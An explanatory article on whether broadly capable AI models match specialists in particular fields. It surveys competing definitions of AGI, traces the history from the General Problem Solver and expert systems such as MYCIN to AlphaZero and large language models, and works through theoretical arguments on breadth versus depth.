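# Generality and expertise in AI: does broad capability bring expert skill in particular fields?

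## What generality and expertise mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, defines AGI similarly but says it is even less well defined than AI. Leading AI companies now aim to build such a machine. For much of its history, the field had narrower aims. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, for example, applied rules taken from human specialists in one field. It is an open question whether a machine that can do almost any intellectual task would also match the specialists in a particular technical field.

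Suppose an AI model can prove difficult theorems, and a computer can check each proof. A laboratory then asks the model which of five research projects to fund for the next two years. Nobody can quickly check that answer, and the model may choose poorly. Whether this model is general, expert, both or neither depends on what those words mean, and researchers use them in conflicting ways.

Training is the process that gives a present-day AI model its abilities. A computer runs the model on a very large number of examples or scored exercises and, after each batch, slightly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its outputs. A general model is a single AI model that developers train on many kinds of data and people use for many kinds of task. A specialist system is an AI system that developers design or train mainly for one field or task, such as Stockfish, which plays chess, or AlphaFold,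 which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data or tasks, makes the distinction less clear. *DBES* (2026), a study of specialization inside large models, describes a common "general-then-specialized" route in fields such as healthcare, law and finance, where developers adapt a strong general model to the field's terminology and standards.

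### Four definitions of generality

Most definitions of AGI combine breadth, or how many fields a system can work in, with depth, or how well it performs in a given field. They differ in how much depth they require and whose performance sets the standard.

The broadest definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) start from an informal idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

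Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, or the system under test, and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes twenty more bits to describe counts about a millionth as much.

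This weighting tends to give specialized systems low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would earn a very high reward at chess but almost none elsewhere, and chess carries little weight because it is complex. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a trivial learning program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation and picks that action nine times out of ten. They also point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

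Under the same weighting, a generalist agent can be mediocre in every complex field and lose very little of its score. Only the maximum score rules this out. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains that the top-scoring agent, a theoretical construction named AIXI, approaches the best possible performance in every environment where a general agent can do so. Nobody can apply the measure directly to a real system, because no program can compute K.

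In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can "buy" skill by building in their own knowledge or adding training data. Given unlimited recordings of play, a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one could master any video game, but it would be useless for anything else. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills across a stated range of tasks. Generality means the ability to handle entirely new tasks across the range of human experience, which Chollet distinguishes from "universality", the ability to handle any practical task in the universe.

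A fast learner who has not yet studied medicine is general in this sense but not a medical expert, though they should be able to become one with study. Chollet expects a system that learns efficiently in a domain to have no trouble developing the corresponding skills, so if it still lacked them after ample practice, that would count against its generality in that domain.

Researchers at Google DeepMind put breadth and depth on separate axes. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out a grid with two columns, "narrow" and "general", and five levels of AI performance:

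| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold |

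Morris and colleagues rate a general AI system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, and it may do far better on some. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and competing models "Emerging AGI", although these models already wrote short essays at the "Competent" level.

A system that is general but not expert thus has its own cell, "Competent AGI", one row before "Expert AGI". From "Competent" upward, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. For writing English, that group is everyone literate and fluent. For machine-learning research, it is roughly the people who do such research, so a "Competent" score there already means matching a typical professional. A Competent AGI could still fall short of that, because it has to perform well on most tasks, not all. Morris and colleagues do not specify the share of tasks, though they expect it to be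 very high and probably below 100 percent. They also leave the list of tasks open. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) offer a finer scale of breadth in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, they object to treating generality as binary and propose five degrees of it.

Under the fourth definition, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), an AI is general if it matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper adapts tests from human psychology to measure ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, the newest model tested, scored 57 percent, including zero for storing new long-term memories. The mathematics section runs from arithmetic to calculus. Hendrycks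 and colleagues deliberately exclude specialized professional know-how from the definition. They use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for an AI that could run the whole cycle of AI research without people, and say it could come before or after AGI.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer framework from Google DeepMind, also compares AI systems with the general population. It proposes ranking them on ten cognitive faculties against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The meaning of a percentile depends on the comparison group. This sample would include few chess masters or oncologists, so a system could outperform 99 percent of it and still fall well short of expert skill in chess or oncology.

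### When "general but not expert" is a contradiction

Other definitions do not allow a general system to lag in any field. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and describes AGI as a superset of all possible narrow AIs. By this definition, a system that could never learn to play chess as well as Stockfish is not general, and neither is any human. Yampolskiy accepts this and treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition that is nearly as strict, which requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans.

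OpenAI's charter falls in between, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Trained people do much of that work, so the definition requires expertise in many occupations. A system that outperforms accountants but trails machine-learning researchers could still qualify, because the definition requires outperforming humans at only "most" of the work.

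*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether an AI must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by the range of tasks: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. A system that is weak in one field within that range fails a definition that requires it to do every task now, but it can still meet one that requires only learning, unless it stays weak after it has had the chance to study. (The paper also argues that human intelligence is too specialized to serve as the model of generality.) Much of the dispute over whether AGI would include expertise is therefore about wording, which experiments can't settle, though they can show how well a given general model performs in a given field.

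### Behind whom, and under what conditions

A claim that a model "lags behind specialists" may compare it with human specialists, with AI built for the field, or with its own skill in other fields, where large differences are called jaggedness. These comparisons can give different results. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is weak beside the best chess programs. A general model could in principle beat Carlsen and lose nearly every game to Stockfish, one of those programs, so it could be accurate to report either that the model outplays specialists or that it lags behind them.

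Conditions matter as much. Testers may examine the model alone, the model with tools such as a search engine, or the model after further training in the field. Chess and medical diagnosis fill in these distinctions differently:

| | Chess | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | Grandmasters | Physicians in the relevant specialty |
| AI built for the field | Stockfish | A program trained to read one type of scan |
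| The model's skill elsewhere | Its mathematics or its programming | Its answers in law or chemistry |
| Model alone | Chooses moves without a chess program | Works from the case notes and its own stored knowledge |
| Model with tools | May run a chess program | May search medical literature and patient records |
| Model after further training | Fine-tuned on recorded games | Fine-tuned on past cases with confirmed diagnoses |

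Each of the three comparisons can be made under each of the three conditions, which gives nine different claims for each field. In chess, a general model that is allowed to run Stockfish can play Stockfish's moves, which closes its gap with the specialist system. This result is fine for someone who wants good moves, but it is no evidence that broad training produced skill at chess.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about this kind of substitution, which they call a "capability contortion". For example, a search tool can make up for a model's unreliable memory and so hide the weakness. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, tools included, because developers often do not disclose the parts and may not be able to separate them. They concede that a model then seems to gain intelligence from the software around it, much as a person might from a calculator. At a minimum, they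 require that the human participants get the same tools. Neither policy is right for every purpose, and some definitions do not fully specify one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the "well-educated adult" standard leaves unclear whether performance in response to prompts is enough.

In medicine it is harder to decide what human performance to compare an AI system with. Physicians look things up, order tests and consult colleagues, so a contest against a doctor working from memory would overstate the system's relative skill. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that testers should compare self-driving cars with drivers who have modern safety aids, if those drivers are the realistic alternative. The form of the task matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that general-purpose systems perform at or above the level of human experts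 on standardized tests in a growing range of well-defined subjects. A written case with one correct diagnosis resembles such a test, but a high score on it is weak evidence that a system can decide what to ask a patient who describes the symptoms badly.

### Artificial expert intelligence

Some researchers think the choice between narrow and general AI leaves out the most useful kind of system. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column to the DeepMind grid, between "narrow" and "general". Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues make a more radical proposal in *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* (2024). They open with a question from the Talmud, whether the better scholar is the one with wide knowledge or the one with exceptional sharpness in a single subject, and they side with sharpness. They argue that generality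 is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence, since humanity's greatest achievements often come from people with deep expertise in a narrow domain. They use the term "artificial expert intelligence" for AI that combines existing knowledge and skill with an expert's ability to solve new problems and recognize the limits of what it knows.

The argument is that errors accumulate over a chain of reasoning. If each step is wrong with probability ε, a chain of k steps is right with probability (1 − ε)^k, or approximately e^(−kε). With an error rate of 1 percent, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and a chain of 500 steps less than 1 percent of the time. A system with a fixed error rate will therefore fail on long, unfamiliar problems, however broad its knowledge.

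The remedy is to test every step. One part of the system generates candidate steps, each with a "validator" that checks whether the step's output is correct on a given example. Another part runs each candidate on m randomly drawn examples and discards any that fails even once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if there are P candidates and m is at least ln(P/δ)/ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ every surviving candidate errs on at most a fraction ε of cases. For 100 candidates, an error limit of 0.1 percent and 99 percent confidence, that comes to about 9,200 examples. For longer chains, the system runs more tests to lower the error per step. If no chain passes, it outputs "I don't know".

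The proposal adds a requirement that breadth and depth, as usually defined, don't capture. A system could reach a high percentile on average and still be unable to keep its errors under control through a long piece of work, or to report that it has failed. It is less certain how widely the idea applies, because the paper offers proofs but no test of a working system. The guarantees also depend on validators and on a further check that the steps together solve the original problem, and somebody has to supply both for each field. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this will be difficult in poorly understood domains. The model that proves theorems can use the program that checks formal proofs as its validator. For the choice between five research projects, the nearest equivalent is to carry out all five and compare the results, which good judgment was supposed to make unnecessary.

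## How AI moved from narrow experts to general models

The early ambition in AI was general, although the field is usually described as starting with narrow programs and becoming general only recently. In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver (GPS). O'Reilly's *GPS*, a textbook chapter about the program, describes the vision as a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it. Expert systems came later, partly because GPS had disappointed.

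### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) outlined the design of the General Problem Solver (GPS) in *Report on a general problem-solving program*. GPS compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference between them and looks for an operator, or permitted step, that would reduce it. The University of Texas at Austin's course notes, *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, describe the "table of connections" that the program uses to make this choice, which lists the operators that may help with each kind of difference. If the chosen operator does not apply yet, the program creates a subgoal of reaching a situation in which it does.

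*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) includes a run of the program on a small logic problem. The task is to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" using fixed rewriting rules. The two halves start in the wrong order, so the program applies a rule that swaps the halves of an "and". The expression then has an "if" where the target has an "or", so the program applies another rule that turns "if not P, then Q" into "P or Q". Finally, it swaps P and Q.

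Nothing in this procedure is specific to logic. Newell describes a core program that took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and contained no facts about any subject. For each class of problems, though, a programmer had to add a "task environment" with the relevant operators, differences and table of connections. The one for logic took about 2,100 words, and the one for missionaries and cannibals, a river-crossing puzzle, took about 900. That version of GPS had only these two task environments, so it could work in only two small fields.

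The search broke down on real problems. With ten possible steps at every point, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and a million billion sequences of fifteen. Looking at differences rules out some of them, but without knowledge of the field far too many remain. Wikipedia's *General Problem Solver* attributes the program's failure to this combinatorial explosion. Newell still kept the general aim. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), a biographical memoir, he worked increasingly on the inflexibilities that kept such programs from becoming a general theory of the mind, and spent the last decade of his career on a system named Soar.

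### DENDRAL and the case for specialist knowledge

In 1965, Edward Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan and Joshua Lederberg began work at Stanford on DENDRAL, a program to identify unknown chemical compounds. A chemist breaks up a sample in a mass spectrometer, which records how many fragments there are of each weight. DENDRAL uses that record to work out the structure of the molecule.

The first design was general. One part of the program listed every chemically plausible structure, and another predicted each candidate's spectrum and compared it with the real one. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg report in *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971) that this stopped working well for larger molecules, because the first part produced too many candidates and the second took too long to test them. They therefore added rules that chemists use to recognize particular families of molecules. For example,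 a ketone's spectrum should have two peaks whose weights add up to the molecule's weight plus 28.

For one amine with 20 carbon atoms, about 14.7 million structures were possible. Rules for reading the mass spectrum cut these to about 1.3 million, and a count of the molecule's methyl groups, taken from a second instrument, left only one. Some of this narrowing came from the extra measurement rather than from expertise. But Feigenbaum and colleagues estimate that the specialized rules also solved amine problems up to 30,000 times faster than the program's most general methods.

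DENDRAL became an expert on some families of molecules, even by the standard of the best human performance, but remained a novice or worse on most of chemistry. Feigenbaum and colleagues saw the same pattern in people. They described human problem solving as weak and shallow outside a person's specialties, and noted that a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. They also discussed a "big switch" theory, in which a general problem solver is a collection of specialists plus a switch that selects the right one.

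When no specialist rules applied, DENDRAL fell back on its general methods. Another program derived new sets of specialist rules, including sets for alcohols, ethers and amines, from part of the general theory of mass spectrometry. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, later described the project as seeking generality by automating the acquisition of specialist knowledge. The rule-deriving program is an early case of general knowledge producing expertise, although the knowledge was general only within one branch of chemistry and people chose which part of the theory to use.

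Drawing on this experience, Feigenbaum (1977) argues in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* that a program's power comes mainly from the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference. He says programs must be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor".

### How an expert system reached a conclusion

Feigenbaum's opening example is PUFF, a program that diagnoses lung disease. Its builders took MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended drugs for serious infections, and replaced its rules about infections with 55 rules about lungs, drawn from one specialist and 100 past cases. The remaining part, the inference engine, applies whatever rules it is given. It works backward from a possible conclusion. To decide whether a patient has emphysema, it finds the rules that could lead to that conclusion and checks their conditions, using measurements or further rules.

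PUFF's rule 31 has four conditions:

- The patient's airways are at least mildly obstructed.
- The lungs' ability to pass gas into the blood is at least mildly impaired.
- Total lung capacity is at least 110 percent of the predicted value.
- The share of that capacity left after breathing out fully is at least 10 points above the predicted share.

If all four hold, the rule concludes that the obstruction is emphysema, with a certainty factor of 0.9. This number is the specialist's judgment of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, not a measured frequency.

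For one patient in Feigenbaum's paper, lung capacity was 127 percent of the predicted value and the remaining share was 21 points too high, so the last two conditions held. Gas transfer was 48 percent of the predicted value, and PUFF reported an impairment. PUFF had to infer the degree of obstruction from three measurements. Two indicated "moderately severe" with certainty 0.7 each, and the third indicated "severe" with certainty 0.9. MYCIN's method combines two certainties a and b for the same conclusion as a + b(1 − a), so "moderately severe" had a combined certainty of 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.91, slightly higher than "severe." Either answer would have satisfied the first condition, so rule 31 applied.

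MYCIN multiplies the rule's factor by the certainty of its least certain condition, so if that condition had a certainty of 0.8, the certainty of the conclusion would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.72. Other rules can then raise or lower the total. In this patient, another rule treated a productive cough as a sign of bronchitis, and PUFF's printed report gave a diagnosis of mixed disease.

On 150 new cases, PUFF and the human expert agreed about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and how closely their severity ratings had to match. Building PUFF took less than 50 hours of contact with the specialist and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering.

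### MYCIN against medical faculty

Agreement with an expert is weaker evidence than a blind comparison. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a blind comparison of MYCIN with nine human prescribers on ten cases of meningitis. MYCIN and the prescribers each chose drugs for every case, and eight specialists judged the choices without knowing who or what had made them. The fuller account by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, explains that the prescribers had to choose before anyone had identified the organism responsible, as doctors often must when delay is dangerous.

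The judges rated 65 percent of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. The University of St Andrews' *Case Study*, a teaching summary, gives approximate scores of 60 for a research fellow, 45 for a resident and 30 for a student.

With eight judges and ten cases, each prescriber received 80 ratings. MYCIN led the best-rated faculty member by two ratings, 52 to 50, which is too few to show that it was better. Its lead over the student, about 28 ratings, is much harder to attribute to chance. The low faculty scores suggest that specialists disagreed considerably about what was acceptable. It is fair to conclude that MYCIN matched specialists at one narrow decision. The test did not cover examining the patient or suspecting meningitis in the first place, and MYCIN never entered routine hospital use.

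### Commercial success, brittleness and upkeep

Digital Equipment Corporation, then a major computer manufacturer, made everyday use of an expert system called R1, later renamed XCON. R1 took a customer's order for a computer, added missing components and worked out how the parts should fit together. It works forward from the order, applying rules whose conditions are met, whereas MYCIN works backward from a possible conclusion. Douglas Lenat and Feigenbaum, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), report that the company had been using and extending R1 since 1981. By 1987 there were thousands of expert systems, in fields from geology to financial services. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimate that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks.

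*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) also describes how abruptly expert systems failed outside their fields. A program for diagnosing skin disease might conclude that an old car with reddish spots on its body had measles, because none of its rules distinguished cars from patients. A human specialist would at least refuse the case. The paper quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who observed that expert systems usually "do not recognize their own limitations".

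Expert systems were also hard to maintain. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, a history of the field, describes how rules that made sense in isolation often had undesirable effects when combined with many others. PUFF's 55 rules form 1,485 pairs that might interact, and 1,000 rules form nearly 500,000. On large systems, experts and engineers could work together for years or even decades. A company whose products kept changing, as Digital's did, had to keep revising its rules. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) were already contrasting the "unrealistic expectations" around the technology with the results of actual projects.

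Lenat's remedy was to give systems broad knowledge. People who run out of specialist knowledge fall back on more general knowledge or on analogies with other fields. For example, an engineer repairing an unfamiliar circuit can use general electronics and, if that fails, switch the device off and on. Lenat and Feigenbaum called this idea the "Breadth Hypothesis". They still held that most of a system's power comes from specific knowledge, and conceded that they had less hard evidence for the value of breadth.

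In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that a person-century of work had produced about a million handwritten statements, a fast rate of roughly 10,000 per person-year. That total was within the range Lenat and Feigenbaum had suggested for the knowledge a writer can assume in any reader, from many hundreds of thousands of facts to a few million. Yet Cyc did not become a system that could read and converse about almost anything. The models that eventually did so learned from text that people had written for other purposes.

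### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The famous game-playing programs moved away from hand-coded knowledge in stages. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of 1997, used special chips to examine up to about 200 million positions a second. It scored them with a formula that its engineers had built and tuned for chess.

AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, relied much more on learning. It learned from records of human games of Go, improved by playing against itself, and searched through possible sequences of moves. In 2016 it won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a 2021 report by a Stanford-based study panel, calls AlphaGo "a triumph of narrow AI". AlphaGo could only play Go, even though the method that produced it was general.

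In 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which used the same learning procedure to master chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from their rules alone. A neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search through possible continuations improved these estimates, and training then adjusted the network to better match the search results and the final outcome of each game. In a 1,000-game match against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. But each of the three games required a separate training run, and the network trained on chess could not play Go.

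PUFF and AlphaZero were both narrow experts, each produced by a reusable procedure. Engineers had to extract PUFF's knowledge from a specialist, while AlphaZero acquired its knowledge through millions of games against itself. Self-play removed the need for a human expert, but only where a computer could simulate the activity perfectly and score the result, which it cannot do for meningitis.

### One model for many tasks

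As late as 2021, the AI100 panel classed all leading AI applications as narrow. It also saw a promising route to generality in models that learn from unlabeled data by predicting missing parts, such as the next word of a text. OpenAI's GPT series used this method. The first GPT, from 2018, needed separate fine-tuning for each task, which produced a set of specialist models built from the same base. GPT-3, from 2020, could attempt a new task from a description and a few examples in its prompt, with no further training.

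GPT-3's skill was very uneven across language tasks. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 71 percent correctly and outperformed models fine-tuned for the task that also could not look anything up. Another test asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, which most readers would find easy. GPT-3 scored 49 percent, no better than guessing and far below fine-tuned models.

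DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, extended the approach to action. A single network, with the same internal numbers for every task, played Atari video games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Its developers trained it on 604 control tasks, and it reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of them. In most cases the "expert" was another AI system. Gato learned largely by imitating recordings of agents that had each been trained on one task, and it still performed worse than the single-game agents it imitated on Atari.

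### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

In the influential 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argues that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a field into their programs. This helps in the short term and satisfies the researchers, but progress eventually levels off. The breakthrough then comes from methods that can use ever more computing power, chiefly search and learning. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

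"The Bitter Lesson" is about general methods, though it is often cited in favor of general models. AlphaZero fits the lesson very well, yet it is an extremely narrow system. The argument also leaves room for applying a general method to the data of a single field, which is how developers built AlphaFold. The lesson does not refute Feigenbaum's view that expertise depends on knowledge of the field. A network that plays excellent Go has acquired a great deal of such knowledge, and Sutton objects only to people building it in by hand. The essay draws on fields with a clear score or abundant examples, so it is less certain how far the lesson extends to work like choosing a research project, where both are scarce.

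MYCIN and AlphaZero show that expertise does not require breadth, and the fate of large rule-based systems is strong evidence that hand-built knowledge scales badly. It is harder to tell from this history whether breadth produces expertise, because systems that became broader also changed in other ways. GPT-3 could do more kinds of task than GPT-2, but it also had more than 100 times as many parameters and used far more training data and computing power. A model trained with the same resources on data from only one field might have been more expert in that field than GPT-3, or less. Researchers would have to train both models and compare them to find out, and none of these milestones included that experiment.

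## What theory says about breadth and depth

When a system with limited capacity learns more fields, it has less capacity for each one. But fields also have things in common, so learning one can help with another. Theorists disagree about which effect matters more, and simple calculations show what the answer depends on.

### The argument that specialists win

Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues argue that AI should specialize. They reason that human intelligence is specialized, that no learning method is best on every problem, and that every real system has finite resources. They conclude that a system focused on one field should outperform one that covers many.

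The claim about humans means that they cannot serve as an example of a general mind. Evolution shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world, so people find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers. The paper considers two reasons for calling humans general. An educated adult can plan, move, see and reason in a wide range of situations, and people can specialize in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. The paper rejects both reasons as circular because they measure generality by human activities. No amount of practice would let a person navigate by echo like a bat or play chess as well as a modern program.

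Goldfeder and colleagues compare a system that uses its energy on a finite set of tasks with one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many. In the second system, each task's share approaches zero. This rules out excellence at everything, but it is a weaker objection to a model that covers a few hundred human professions. In that case the objection depends on the size of each share, which the paper does not calculate.

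The paper also draws on biology and economics. An organism that can live in many environments never has the ideal traits for any one of them, and markets eliminate firms that perform too poorly. These analogies are suggestive at best, because a computer can store two programs and run whichever one it needs, while an animal's limbs cannot be both ideal fins and ideal wings.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry will probably not match a protein specialist such as AlphaFold, unless it divides into specialized parts. They accept Sutton's "bitter lesson" and agree that building knowledge of proteins into a system becomes less useful as computing power grows, but they expect focusing a system on proteins to remain useful.

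Their proposal still gives breadth a large role. They want systems that learn new skills quickly, which they say requires generic knowledge that a system can acquire from large amounts of unlabeled data. They object mainly to expecting one undivided model to excel at everything afterward.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general and universal intelligence

LeCun had made the point about humans more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialized. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him explaining that people don't notice this specialization because they can only consider problems they can imagine.

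Even a large model can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible rules for sorting small pictures into two groups. Fifty black-or-white pixels can form 2^50 pictures, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A rule that answers yes or no for every picture needs one bit per picture, so there are 2^(1.1 quadrillion) such rules. A model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16 trillion) settings, and each setting can represent at most one rule.

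Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean an architecture that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, which is a weaker notion than Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. He regards brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealized computer that can carry out any computation. According to The Decoder, he accepts that a finite system must specialize to some degree in whatever it is learning. He also finds it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, even if Magnus Carlsen does not play it perfectly.

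Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain approximates a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, its memory, time and attention are limited, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Neither argument settles whether a general model would lag behind specialists. Hassabis describes what a system could eventually learn, but a model that could learn oncology in principle might still be a poor oncologist. LeCun's argument concerns all possible problems, but nearly all of the yes-or-no rules in the pixel example are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn, so being unable to represent them doesn't make a model worse at medicine or programming.

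### The No Free Lunch theorem

Both sides accept the No Free Lunch theorems, a family of results about learning when nothing is known about the problem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives David Wolpert's 1996 version, in which every learner averages 50 percent accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no classification problems.

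A case with three examples shows why. Suppose a researcher tests a drug at a low, a medium and a high dose, and writes 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. There are eight possible sets of results. A learner sees the first two results and must predict the third. One simple learner always copies the second result:

| Results (low, medium, high) | Prediction for the high dose | Correct? | Never decreases? |
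|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | No | No |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | No | No |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | No | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Copying is correct in four of the eight cases, and no other method does better. For any first two results, there are exactly two cases, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other.

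Now suppose that any dose above an effective dose also works. The results can then never go from 1 to 0, which leaves four possible rows. Copying is correct in three of them, or 75 percent if the rows are equally likely. Even a specialist who knows this rule cannot do better, because after two failures the third result could still be either 0 or 1.

The same method also works in a field with the opposite pattern. If a biologist records whether a fish survives at three rising temperatures, the results may go from 1 to 0 but never back. Copying is again correct in three of the four possible rows, and no specialist can beat it. It fails completely only where results alternate, as in 0, 1, 0. So whether one method can match specialists in several fields depends on what patterns those fields have, and the theorem assumes that they have none.

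Goldblum and colleagues argue that real fields share a great deal of structure. They measure structure using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Real data sets are highly compressible, whereas the chance that any program can shorten a random string of bits by 20 bits or more is at most about one in 500,000. Neural networks also favor simple patterns, even in fields they were not designed for. Goldblum and colleagues arranged tables of data about subjects such as airline delays as images and fed them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still learned to make useful predictions.

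A learner can also contain several specialized methods and choose among them by testing each on examples it has set aside. A standard bound shows how reliable the choice is. With M methods, n test examples and a permitted failure probability δ, no method's true error rate exceeds its measured error rate by more than

√((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For 100 methods, 100,000 test examples and 99 percent confidence, this is about 0.7 percentage points, so breadth does very little harm. With only 50 test examples, it is about 30 percentage points, and the learner could easily pick a bad method. A broad system can therefore find the right approach much more reliably in a field with many checkable results than in one with a few dozen, such as the outcomes of a laboratory's major decisions about what to research.

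The No Free Lunch theorem is about learning methods, while the dispute over general models is mostly about trained models. Developers can train the same kind of neural network in the same way to produce either a medical specialist or a general model, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The case for the specialist has to be based on what happens when many fields share the same parameters.

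### How much capacity breadth costs

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a study of models trained on many languages, build on a standard formula for a language model's loss, or prediction error:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest of the loss is reducible, since a larger model or more text can lower it. Researchers estimate the other constants from experiments.

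Suppose that text is plentiful, so that only the term with N matters, and take α to be 0.3 for illustration. A specialist with N parameters then has a reducible loss of A/N^0.3. A general model of the same size learns ten fields that have nothing in common, and gives each field a tenth of its parameters. Its reducible loss in each field is

A/(N/10)^0.3 = 10^0.3 × A/N^0.3 ≈ 2 × A/N^0.3

This is twice the specialist's. If developers make the general model ten times larger, each field gets N parameters and the gap disappears.

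The result depends heavily on the exponent. With α at 0.1, ten unrelated fields would raise the reducible loss by only 26 percent, and with α at 0.5 they would more than triple it. The gap also returns if the specialist's developers make their model ten times larger. At equal size, the general model's reducible loss is always double the specialist's, but both losses shrink as the models grow. If both models were a thousand times larger, their reducible losses and the difference between them would be about an eighth as large. The formula does not show whether the remaining difference would matter to a doctor or an engineer, because loss is only loosely related to professional skill.

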